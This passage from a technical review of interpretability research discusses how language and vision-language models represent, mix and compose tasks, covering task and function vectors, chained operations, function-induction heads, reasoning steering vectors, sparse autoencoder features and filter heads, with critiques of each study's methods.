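$$P(y) \approx p\,P(y \mid \text{opposite}) + (1-p)\,P(y \mid \text{French}),$$

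where $p$ is how strongly the model leans toward opposites.

When a prompt mixes examples of several tasks, a language model can give substantial probability to the right answer for each task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that shuffled together examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each. In one set of tasks, the examples were sums with answers written in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four right answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. They call this "task superposition", and they found it in all three models on all four sets of tasks.

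The probabilities a model gives to the tasks don't exactly match the proportions of examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent or its capitalized name, although the prompt contained equally many examples of each. All three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word when some examples gave the last letter and the others gave the first.

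Xiong and colleagues describe an answer like "cent soixante-quatorze" as a composition of addition and translation. That is true in a sense, but the prompt contained 20 examples of sums with French answers, so the model only had to assign some of its probability to a combined task it had already been shown.

*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) found that examples of separate tasks are often not enough to make a model combine them. Llama 2 70B scored 100% on capitalizing words and 100% on swapping them. On queries that required both, its accuracy was 37% when the prompt contained examples of each task separately and 100% when the examples showed the combination. Some combinations were easier. The same model scored 97% on combining capitalizing with adding one to a number. But all nine models scored zero on combining swapping with giving opposites, even though they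 got 51 to 68% of the opposites right when that was the only task.

A model can mix tasks without seeing mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a transformer with about 86 million weights to copy one character from a string of eight. Within each training prompt, every example copied the character at the same position. When they tested the model on an even mix of examples that copied the second character and examples that copied the sixth, it gave each character about half the probability. They also describe a seven-layer transformer designed to mix tasks. It runs every task in parallel, checks which tasks each example fits, and weights the answers accordingly. This design shows that the transformer architecture can mix tasks, but a trained model may do it another way.

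They used the method of Hendel and colleagues to extract task vectors from Llama-3 8B on prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. In a two-dimensional plot, vectors from prompts that mix two tasks lie roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, and vectors from an equal mixture of three lie near the middle. We would expect this if a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures. However, the plot's axes are chosen to separate the groups as well as possible, so it can't show whether the mixed vectors lie off the line in other dimensions.

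They then made the mixture by hand. One task was to copy the first of two items and the other was to copy the second:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda\,v_{\text{copy first}} + (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{copy second}}.$$

As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, the probability shifts from the first item to the second, and in between the model assigns some to each. The same happened with the vectors for writing a number in German and in Italian, although much of the probability there went to irrelevant answers. The two correct answers still usually ranked highest. Mixed examples in the prompt produced fewer irrelevant answers and a smoother shift. Xiong and colleagues conclude that combining vectors is enough to produce mixing but doesn't fully explain how the model does it.

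The mixture is also short-lived. After writing the first token, the model tends to settle on the one task that token fits. Larger models are better at handling several tasks at once before that point. In a test with six operations on a two-digit number, including doubling and squaring, larger Qwen-1.5 models generally had more of the right answers among their six most likely outputs.

This distinction makes the results for Llama 2 70B more convincing. With the sum of Last-Copy and First-Capital, the model gave the last country's capital 94% of the time, whereas a mere mix of the two tasks would have produced "France" or "Rome". The composed vector also lies outside the triangle formed by the other three, at the fourth corner of the parallelogram, while an interpolated vector lies between the vectors that went into it. So the later layers can produce sensible output from at least one kind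 of vector that isn't a blend of vectors for known tasks.

### Adding attributes in models that see images

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested addition in three models that accept images and text. Their basic tasks concern a single attribute of an object: its shape, colour, material, size or position. The combined tasks concern two attributes at once. They extracted each task vector from three examples and a dummy query, much as Hendel and colleagues did, but added it to the new prompt's hidden state instead of overwriting that state. For colour and material, the composed vector is

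$$\theta^*_{\text{colour-material}} = \theta_{\text{colour}} + \theta_{\text{material}}.$$

The formula adds the two vectors without subtracting anything, so it doubles whatever they share. A sum also can't represent order, but that doesn't matter here because the model can check the two attributes in either order.

They used images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA, a collection of photographs. Each accuracy below is an average over three runs with 200 CLEVR questions. The table includes only the five pairs of attributes that they tested in all three models.

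| Attributes | IDEFICS-8B, extracted | IDEFICS-8B, composed | LLaVA-1.5-7B, extracted | LLaVA-1.5-7B, composed | Qwen2-VL-7B, extracted | Qwen2-VL-7B, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and material | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Colour and size | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Shape and colour | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Shape and position | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
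| Size and position | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In IDEFICS-8B, addition works about as well as extraction on average. Over all ten pairs of attributes, the extracted vectors score 0.685 and the composed ones 0.665, compared with 0.735 for three examples in the prompt. For individual pairs, the extracted and composed scores differ by up to about 0.2 in either direction, but scores also vary a lot between runs. For example, the composed vector for shape and colour has a standard deviation of 0.34.

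In Qwen2-VL-7B, addition mostly fails. The extracted vectors work well on four of the five pairs, but the composed vectors never score above 0.25. The pattern is the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B for the two pairs that involve position. On its other three pairs, the extracted and composed vectors are both weak, so those pairs can't show whether addition works. Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in these models are additively compositional, but that conclusion seems too strong for CLEVR.

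The GQA results fit their conclusion much better. For all three pairs of attributes in all three models, the extracted and composed vectors both score around 0.6 to 0.7, within 0.04 of each other. It isn't clear why photographs are so much easier for Qwen2-VL-7B than simple shapes. The number of examples also makes a surprising difference. For shape and colour on CLEVR in that model, vectors from two examples scored 0.73 when extracted and 0.50 when composed, while vectors from three examples scored 0.35 and 0.18.

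Adding the vectors for three attributes also worked in some cases. For colour, size and material, the composed vector scored 0.96 and the extracted vector 0.86. For shape, colour and position, the composed vector was clearly worse, scoring 0.52 against the extracted vector's 0.77. The composed vector was slightly better on the two remaining combinations.

The baseline in these experiments is the sum of randomly chosen attribute vectors. In IDEFICS-8B, random pairs averaged 0.39 on CLEVR, so the choice of vectors clearly matters. But a random pair is often partly right. If any two of the five attributes can be drawn, six of the ten possible pairs share exactly one attribute with the correct pair. The wrong vector in such a pair may lower the score, so the baseline doesn't measure how well one correct vector would do alone.

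That control is missing here too, and it matters more than it does for lists. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an image comes with the words "red cube" and the model has to answer "yes" or "no". If the other tasks have this form, a model that checks only the colour will be wrong only on red objects of other shapes. A vector for one attribute might therefore score well on the combined task without any composition, whereas in the list task, copying the last country can never produce "Paris".

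Shi and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time and found that seven of the ten heads that mattered most were the same for a composed vector and an extracted one. In addition, a word such as "red" had nearly the same representation in a one-attribute prompt as in a two-attribute prompt, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for different words. They take this as a sign that the model represents a complex task as a superposition of simple ones. But this is weak support, because a word could keep its representation across prompts however the model represents the task.

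The similarity between composed and extracted vectors is also a poor guide to whether the composed vectors work. On CLEVR, their cosine similarity is 0.85 to 0.90 in Qwen2-VL-7B, higher than the 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS-8B, where the composed vectors work far better. Even random sums reach 0.76 to 0.80 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Most of that similarity must come from what all the attribute vectors share, and whether the sum works apparently depends on the small remainder.

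## Are chained tasks built from the vectors of their steps?

A sum of two vectors doesn't show which task comes first. The order didn't matter when Todd and colleagues added vectors for list tasks, because choosing the last country and then naming its capital gives the same answer as naming every capital and then choosing the last. In a chained task, the second operation works on the result of the first, and the order usually matters.

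### The same sum for two different chains

Dropping the last letter of "responsible" gives "responsibl", and reversing that gives "lbisnopser". Reversing the word first gives "elbisnopser", and dropping the last letter then gives "elbisnopse".

If $f$ drops the letter and $g$ reverses, the chains $g(f(x))$ and $f(g(x))$ differ, but the sum of the two operations' vectors, $v_f + v_g$, is the same for both. Injecting this sum at the same point in the same prompt puts the model in the same state and produces the same output for both chains, so it must fail on at least one of them. The same problem arises in arithmetic. If $f$ adds 10 and $g$ doubles, 699 becomes 1,418 in one order and 1,408 in the other.

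An obvious remedy is to mark each vector with its position in the chain, by adding a vector $p_1$ to the first operation and $p_2$ to the second. But this doesn't work either, because

$$(v_f + p_1) + (v_g + p_2) = (v_g + p_1) + (v_f + p_2).$$

An operation's position in the chain would have to change its vector in a way specific to that operation. "Reverse" would then need one vector for coming first and an unrelated one for coming second, which would make it less reusable. Another option is to inject the two vectors at different layers, so that the model starts one operation before the other.

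For some chains, such as giving a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, the order of the steps doesn't matter. For others, the model might have a default order, and the sum would then work for one chain and fail for its reverse. Testing both orders of the same pair is therefore much more informative than testing one.

### Two routes to the same answer

Before asking whether a chain's vector contains the vectors of its steps, we should ask whether the model performs the steps at all. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a chained task, showing only the input and the final answer. They tested 18 tasks, including these:

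| Chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Film to director to birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Landmark to country to capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Product to company to chief executive | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1,022 → 2,044 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |

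A model that can do both steps of a chained task may still fail at the chain. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100% of the queries for which it could do each step separately. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion weights. The 70B model failed much less often when given an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", so part of the difficulty is working out the chain from the examples.

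To see how the model gets the chains right, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to every layer, at the tokens from the query to the point where the model answers. They scored each candidate word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. If the intermediate answer $f(x)$ scores highly at some layer, the model has apparently computed it as a step toward the final answer.

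For opposites in Spanish, the English opposite shows up clearly before the Spanish word does, but for directors' birth years the lens shows no trace of the director. Most individual queries were similarly clear-cut, with the best score of an intermediate answer either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of them. Models used both routes successfully, and the route was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

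The researchers tested whether the visible intermediate answers have any effect. While the model was finding the German opposite of one word, they took the state in which the opposite was most readable. They copied it into a run where the model was finding the Spanish opposite of a second word. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average. The score of the Spanish opposite of the first word rose by 0.20, as expected if the copied state contained the opposite and the model then translated it. But the score of the German answer rose by 0.24, so the state also contained either that answer or something like the function vector for German. Both rises are small compared with the fall, so copying the state mostly disrupted the run.

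### When a chain is a single relation

Whether a model produces an intermediate answer seems to depend on how its vectors for the inputs and answers are arranged. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed step from the input's embedding to the output vector of the answer's first token, like the step from "king" to "queen". They fitted the step on 100 examples and measured how well it pointed to the remaining answers. The better the step predicted those answers, the less sign there was of an intermediate answer. In Llama 3 3B, this relation had an $r^2$ of 0.65 across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse. The average $r^2$ over five models was 0.66.

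The relation is strong, but three of the 12 tasks combine opposites with a translation, so those three are not really separate cases. The strength also depends on how the researchers read the hidden states. When they instead inserted the states into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, $r^2$ fell to 0.30.

The measure of fit can also be misleading, because the best fixed step leads from the average input to the average answer. If the answers lie close together, as the first tokens of birth years probably do, the step will land near them even if it doesn't capture which film goes with which year. Refitting the step after shuffling the answers among the questions would show how much of the fit comes from the answers being close together.

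If the direct route is real, it favours the view that a task's representation is specific to that task. A general "birth year of" operation needs a person as input, and on that route the model never seems to produce one. "Film to director's birth year" would then be a single relation, and a vector extracted from its examples would trigger that whole relation. Adding the vectors for "director of" and "birth year of" wouldn't reproduce it, because neither triggers the same computation. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives may be whatever relations its training has represented well, and that it chains steps only for the rest. If so, we can't identify the primitives by analysing the task, because a task we would split into two steps may be a primitive in the model.

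However, the logit lens can miss information that the model holds in another form, so the model may still represent the director. The model may also have a shortcut, because a film's title suggests roughly when it came out, and therefore roughly when its director was born. Such a guess will sometimes be exactly right, and the model can make it without representing the director or memorising a link between films and birth years.

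The study doesn't compare function vectors. A natural next step would be to extract them for each operation and for the whole chain, then check whether the sum of the operations' vectors works better on tasks where the intermediate answer is visible. The tasks where order matters most would be hard to include, because Llama 3 3B got too few answers right on "drop the last letter, then reverse" for the researchers to analyse how it does the task.

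### Examples of the steps can get in the way

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that models usually do worse on a chained task when the prompt also includes examples of its individual steps. In one of their tasks, a star before two words means "give the opposites" and a hash after them means "swap", so "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The prompts mixed examples of each operation alone with up to ten examples of both together.

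In most of the 12 models tested, accuracy on the combined task fell as the number of single-operation examples rose. In Llama 13B, it fell by 7.5% on average when examples of each operation increased from 2 to 30. Wrong answers were often the result of applying only one operation, and adding examples of that operation made this error more common. More examples of the combined task helped.

We would expect this if the prompt's vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from its examples, as Wang and colleagues found for examples of a single task. Each example of "give the opposites" would then push the model toward doing only that. Order can't explain the failure, because swapping two words and replacing them with their opposites gives the same result in either order. Changing the operator symbols in the combined examples largely removed the influence of the single-operation examples,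 so the models seem to match queries to examples mostly by symbol. Liu and colleagues also got better results by rewriting each single-operation example as a chain with one step missing, which shows the model where the operation belongs.

### Add, then add one

A model can learn an unfamiliar second step when every example shows the whole chain. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six models on prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is "7". All six learned the pattern to some degree, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The models couldn't have copied the right answer, because it never appeared among the examples.

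To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2-9B, they used path patching, which replaces a component's output but lets the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. They ran the model on off-by-one sums and on normal sums, then moved one head's output from the normal run into the off-by-one run. Let $D$ be the model's score for "6" minus its score for "7". The share of the difference between the two runs that a head accounts for is

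$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}{D_{\text{normal}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}.$$

For example, if $D$ is 4 on normal sums and −2 on off-by-one sums, and the replacement raises the off-by-one value to −0.38, the head accounts for $1.62/6 = 27\%$ of the difference. This is the actual share for the head highlighted in the paper, which is in layer 39.

They propose that the model works as follows:

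1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the early layers prepare the answer "2".
2. The next token is "3". Heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch there.
3. At the last equals sign, other heads attend to the earlier answers, collect the mismatch and write "+1" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call them function-induction heads.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the model's own answer to "3+3".

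This resembles ordinary induction, except that the heads carry over a change to the answer instead of a token. The strongest evidence comes from removing the six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with those they produce on normal sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the normal sum every time. Removing six random heads made little difference. The model can therefore add without the second step, which is good evidence that it uses two steps here.

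### Several heads make one "+1"

No single head carries out all of "+1". Ye and colleagues added the outputs of individual heads to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the digit. One head mainly raised the score of the next digit, another raised the scores of all higher digits, a third lowered the score of the digit itself, and a fourth lowered the score of the digit before it. The table uses invented numbers to show how such effects could add up when the input is 3.

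| Effect of the head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the next digit | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Raises all higher digits | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Lowers the digit itself | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the digit before it | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In the experiment, the summed outputs of nine heads acted as "+1" across the digits. The heads also seem to serve more than one function. One in layer 25 had its strongest effect when the examples required adding or subtracting 2, but it also helped with shifts of 1 by suppressing the original digit. So a function like "+1" may itself combine smaller, reusable parts.

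The same six heads also matter in other tasks that involve a shift. Ye and colleagues tested addition with 2 added to the result, multiple-choice questions where the answer moves forward one letter, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, and addition in base 8. Removing the heads greatly reduced accuracy on all four, and the model mostly gave the unshifted answers instead. The model kept some of its ability on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other heads must contribute to those tasks.

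Base-8 addition shows the limits of this reuse. In base 8, 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, so a model can often get the answer by adding normally and then adding 2 to the last digit. But this correction applies only when the last digits add up to 8 or more, and some sums also need a change to the first digit. Gemma-2-9B made a correction in 7% of the cases that didn't need one, and made the right correction in only about 15% of the cases that did. It can learn the shift from the examples, but it mostly fails to learn when to apply it.

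In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues chose are all below layer 20. A function vector built from those function-vector heads on off-by-one prompts could therefore leave out the "+1" entirely. The depth of the function-induction heads suggests how a model can keep steps in order without a vector that encodes the order. The early layers do the addition before the late ones change the result. This arrangement is less flexible than a general rule for chaining, because an operation the model can perform only in late layers can't easily come first.

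Ye and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism for every function. The second steps in their tasks are all shifts of some kind, and the heads they identified don't fully account for the model's behaviour. In off-by-one addition, the order of the steps makes no difference, since $(a+b)+1 = (a+1)+b$. The shifted multiple-choice questions are a better example of a real chain, because the model has to choose an answer before it can move to the next letter.

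### Vectors for steps of written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text shows the order of the steps, and an experimenter can try to trigger one step at a time. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for such steps, mainly in Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it trained for reasoning. Most of the experiments use the travelling salesperson problem, in which the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

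The researchers recorded Phi-4's hidden state in layer 17 at every token of several written solutions and used a standard algorithm to sort these states into 50 clusters. Then they read the tokens in each cluster and named the clearest ones. One cluster, for example, was active where the model picked the nearest city, and another where it added up distances. GPT-4o produced similar labels. To turn a cluster into a vector, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads, about 2% of the total, over the tokens in that cluster.

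They had chosen those heads by AIE on six simple word tasks, including antonyms and capitals, so it is a little surprising that the heads also yield working vectors for steps in a route search. This is some evidence that different tasks share heads.

For the main test, they gave Phi-4 a problem followed by some random routes, and injected a vector while it continued the solution. The table shows how much each vector changed the behaviour it should affect, compared with no injection. "Best setting" is the largest effect over all the layers and strengths they tried, and "fixed setting" uses layer 17 and a strength of 1.25 for every vector. In the "how soon" rows, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier.

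| Behaviour | Best setting | Fixed setting | Best setting, minus effect of late injection | Vector rebuilt from its top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% | +33.2% | +21.1% |
| Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% | +73.9% | +62.0% |
| How soon it adds up distances | −86.5% | −85.9% | −44.8% | −71.9% |
| How soon it gives a final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −63.5% | −16.2% |
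| Verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +516.3% | +71.7% |
| Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +1,059.8% | +2,458.5% |

The last two columns control for the possibility that a vector only makes certain words more likely. In the first control, the researchers injected the vector after the last layer, where it can change word scores but not any further computation, and subtracted that effect. In the second, they built a new vector that matches only the original's top decoded tokens, as Todd and colleagues had done. Most of the original vectors do more than either control can explain. The exception is comparison words, which the rebuilt vector increased more than twice as much as the original did.

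### Saying "check" and checking

A behaviour can appear more often in the text without the model carrying out the operation. Nearest-neighbour routes are the most convincing measure because writing "nearest" isn't enough. A route counts only if it goes to the closest unvisited city each time. But the effect on these routes nearly vanished at the fixed setting, and the researchers found that it needs an earlier layer.

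The other measures are easier to satisfy. A sum of several numbers satisfies the distance measure, even if the total is wrong. For final answers, Lippl and colleagues checked that the model gave a properly formatted answer with a valid route. Such answers came 62.1% sooner with the vector. But a valid route can be long, and answering sooner leaves less time to find a better one.

Verification is the weakest case, because the measure only counts words. At the setting that produced the most verification words, the number of different routes fell by 97.7%, and the first sum of distances came almost four times as late. Since the model proposed almost no new routes and did much less arithmetic, it could have been checking the routes in the prompt, but it could also have been repeating words associated with checking. At the fixed setting, verification words became rarer, although Lippl and colleagues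 describe nearest-neighbour routes as the only exception there.

None of the six measures records whether the model found a shorter route. A better test of verification would be to put a wrong sum into the solution and see whether the vector makes the model more likely to correct it.

### Adding and moving the reasoning vectors

Subtracting the distance vector instead of adding it made the model less likely to compute a distance. Lippl and colleagues tested addition on short tasks without written reasoning. One vector came from naming the last point on a path, and the other from naming the point with the higher reward. The combined task is to name the path end point with the highest reward. In one example, the paths are B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, and the prompt lists rewards of 65 for A, 15 for V, and both 75 and 45 for Y, which is on neither path. The answer is A.

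In Llama 3 8B, the sum of the two vectors worked nearly as well as examples of the combined task, and better than either vector alone. Earlier tests of addition lacked this comparison with the individual vectors. Among Phi-4, its reasoning version and three Qwen models, the sum worked in some but not in others.

However, the model can solve this task without applying either operation to the other's result. Suppose one vector adds 1 to the score of every end point and the other adds a hundredth of the reward. Then A scores 1.65, V scores 1.15 and Y scores at most 0.75, so A has the highest score. The experiment is good evidence that two preferences can add up in some models, but it doesn't show that a sum of vectors can produce $g(f(x))$.

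The vectors also had some effect outside the tasks they came from. The researchers took vectors for "first point" and "last point" from short path tasks and injected them into Phi-4's route searches, just after it had written out a route. The "first point" vector made Phi-4 mention the route's first city more often ($p < 10^{-6}$), but the "last point" vector did not ($p = 0.74$). For the last city, only the "last point" vector increased mentions. These distinct effects in a very different text are fairly strong evidence of reuse.

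The transfer from mathematics is less specific. Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors from solutions to AIME, an American mathematics competition, and injected them into route searches. The vectors for solving equations, verifying, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning all increased the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes. Since vectors for such different steps all had this effect, it probably comes from something they share, such as a general push toward working through a problem.

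### Negation in unfamiliar sentences

A reusable operation should also work on combinations of words that weren't in the examples. Anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested this with sentences from real reviews, using GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The two tasks were to find the negation word and to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

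On new sentences, function vectors and task vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at finding the negation word, counting only sentences that the models got right with ten examples. But "not" is the correct answer for 64.7% of all the test sentences, and the models with ten examples scored 62.0% and 64.3%. A vector that only made the model output "not" could therefore score very well. Counting only the sentences with "no" or "n't" would show whether the vectors do more than that.

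For negation scope, the vectors recovered between 0 and 50% of the answers. The researchers had already marked the negation word in each sentence, so the model only had to work out what the word affected and didn't have to chain this with finding it. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble with the idea of scope itself, or with extracting several tokens at once.

The results with examples point to a different problem with chaining. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 76.0% when asked to copy out a negation and its scope, 69.8% when asked to put brackets around the scope, 32.6% when asked to give only the last word of the scope, and zero when asked to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. If the model could find the scope and then pass it to whatever step came next, giving the last word should have been about as easy as copying out the whole phrase.

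## Do different tasks share smaller parts?

Even if every task has its own vector, different vectors could share some parts. There are hints of this in the heads that together produce "+1" and in the vectors for reasoning steps that also worked in other problems. Splitting vectors into parts that each represent less than a whole task would test this more directly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. Researchers train it on a language model's hidden states from large amounts of ordinary text, and it learns to approximate each state $h$ as a sum of a few directions, known as features:

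$$h \approx b + c_1d_1 + c_2d_2 + \dots + c_nd_n.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the features, and each $c_i$ measures how active feature $d_i$ is. There are usually thousands of features, but training penalizes the sum of the $c_i$, so nearly all the $c_i$ are zero for any one state. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is most active.

If task vectors have shared parts, an SAE might decompose the French vector into "translate" and "French" features, and the Spanish vector into "translate" and "Spanish" features. Otherwise, each vector might have its own feature.

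### Reducing a task vector to a few features

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this on 23 tasks, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. To get a task vector, they averaged the hidden states at the arrows of many few-shot prompts. When they passed this average through an SAE, it gave more than ten active features per vector, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector was less effective than the original. One reason is that the SAE was trained on individual hidden states, so an average of many states is an unusual input.

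They therefore adjusted the coefficients. They added the rebuilt vector to zero-shot prompts, measured how badly the model predicted the answer, and used gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,(|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots + |c_n|).$$

The second term removes any feature that reduces the error by less than the penalty it adds. In Gemma 1 2B, this removed up to 70% of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect. The reduction was 50 to 80% across the other models and SAEs they tried. Like Kang and colleagues, they fitted the vectors to correct answers, so the model's own state may combine the features in different proportions.

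### Features for detecting and triggering a task

Some of the remaining features are clearly related to the task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these "task-execution features". But if task vectors act as references, such a feature probably only triggers the task.

They also found "task-detection features", which are active on the word that completes an instance of the task, such as "cold". The table shows how the total activation of each kind of feature is divided across the parts of a few-shot prompt.

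| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Example output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Example input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When they removed a task's main detection feature, its main execution feature usually became much less active. They held the attention patterns fixed, so the drop must have come from what the attention heads copied, not where the heads attended. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for giving the "-ing" form of a verb.

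To measure how much of the model's performance depends on such features, they kept only the most important ones and set the rest to zero. They scored the result on a scale from 0, the performance with all the features removed, to 1, the full model's performance. They counted a feature separately for each kind of token, such as arrows or example outputs, and the 500 most important features reached an average score of 0.6. The search covered only layers 10 to 17, so the score leaves out anything that earlier layers contribute. When they removed features only from layers 11 and 12, keeping 10 to 60 features was enough for the same score.

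### Mostly one task per feature

Kharlapenko and colleagues then injected each execution feature alone into zero-shot prompts for every task. Most features helped only one task. The main exceptions were in translation, where a general translation feature helped several tasks but needed a second feature to encode the language. This fits Laiyk and colleagues' earlier evidence that a French vector has a large "translate" part and a smaller "French" part.

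Detection features and the larger sets were about as specific as execution features. When the researchers removed a task's most important features until its score fell to 0.3, performance on other tasks mostly held, except when the tasks were closely related, such as naming a person's language and naming a place's language.

The evidence suggests that each task uses one or a few features, and that related tasks share some of them. Li and Subramani found much more sharing of heads and MLP blocks between tasks, but both results can be right, because one head can write a different feature for each task.

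However, the method may understate how much tasks share. Before plotting the results, Kharlapenko and colleagues rescaled the effects for each task, set small ones to zero and left out features that were weak on every task. A shared part could easily be weak when injected alone. For example, a part that represents "give a one-word answer" might be necessary for 20 tasks without being enough to trigger any of them.

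The reverse experiment gives some support for this. The researchers subtracted features from prompts with 32 examples and measured the drop in accuracy. The effects were much less specific to particular tasks, and subtracting features that weren't tied to any one task lowered accuracy considerably. Many tasks may rely on some general features, but the researchers point out that subtracting too much of almost any feature can also disrupt a model.

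### A filter with a separate condition

The best evidence for a shared part comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers look for an operation that takes an input. Programming languages often have a "filter" function, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet the condition. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar operation in Llama 3.3 70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. A typical prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then asks for the fruit.

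Some attention heads in the middle layers attend to "Peach" from the last token of this prompt. Since attention depends on how well queries match keys, the query might encode "is it a fruit?" and the keys might encode what each item is. To test this, the researchers took the query vectors from a prompt asking for a fruit and put them into a prompt that listed other items and asked for a vehicle. If the queries encode the condition, the model should choose the fruit from the second list.

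They trained a selection over all the heads to find the ones that best produced this switch, with a penalty for choosing too many. This selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. On new examples, moving the queries of these heads made the model prefer the right item in 86.3% of cases, while moving the queries of 79 random heads did so in none.

The researchers chose the heads using only conditions about the kind of object, such as fruit or vehicle, but the same heads also worked for some other conditions. The table shows how often the model preferred the item that met the transferred condition.

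| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Telling Llama to recall the relevant facts before it read the list raised the score for landmarks to 0.670 and for nationalities to 0.625. This suggests that part of the difficulty is retrieving the facts about each item, not applying the condition. The heads seem to filter by meaning, so the model must find rhymes in some other way.

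The condition also transfers between languages. Sharma and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai in Gemma, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. A condition from an English prompt worked as well on a Thai list (0.852) as on an English one (0.824). Changing from a list on one line to a bulleted list also made almost no difference. In Llama, the score stayed near 0.8 even when the list contained seven other items.

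The transferred condition still worked 80% of the time when the source list contained no fruit. This suggests that the queries encode the condition rather than the previous answer. If the list had contained fruit and the source prompt's answer was "plum", its query might have attended to "apple" simply because apples resemble plums.

After moving the queries, they also swapped the key vectors of the matching item and an unrelated item. The model then preferred the unrelated item 78% of the time. So these heads seem to compare a condition in the query with a description of each item in the keys.

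### Why a separate condition is stronger evidence

Suppose one function vector makes a model find fruits and another makes it find vehicles. The model could have one search procedure with two settings, or two procedures with nothing in common. Both vectors would work in either case, so we can't tell from their success which is true.

With filter heads, the condition can change while the heads and the list stay the same, or the list can change while the condition stays the same. If $C$ is the list and $\psi$ is the condition, the operation has the form

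$$\text{filter}(C, \psi).$$

Ten conditions and six languages make 60 tasks. If each task had its own vector, finding the first 59 might not help find the last. With a general filter, a condition taken from one language should work in the other five without further fitting, so the hypothesis makes many predictions that could fail. The parts also combine in a known way, because every head compares queries with keys by the same rule.

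Still, the filter is easier to separate from some later steps than from others. Sharma and colleagues also tested tasks in which the model has to do something more with the matching items, and removed the filter heads they had found for each task. They used only prompts that the model normally answers correctly, so accuracy was 100% before the removal.

| Task | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
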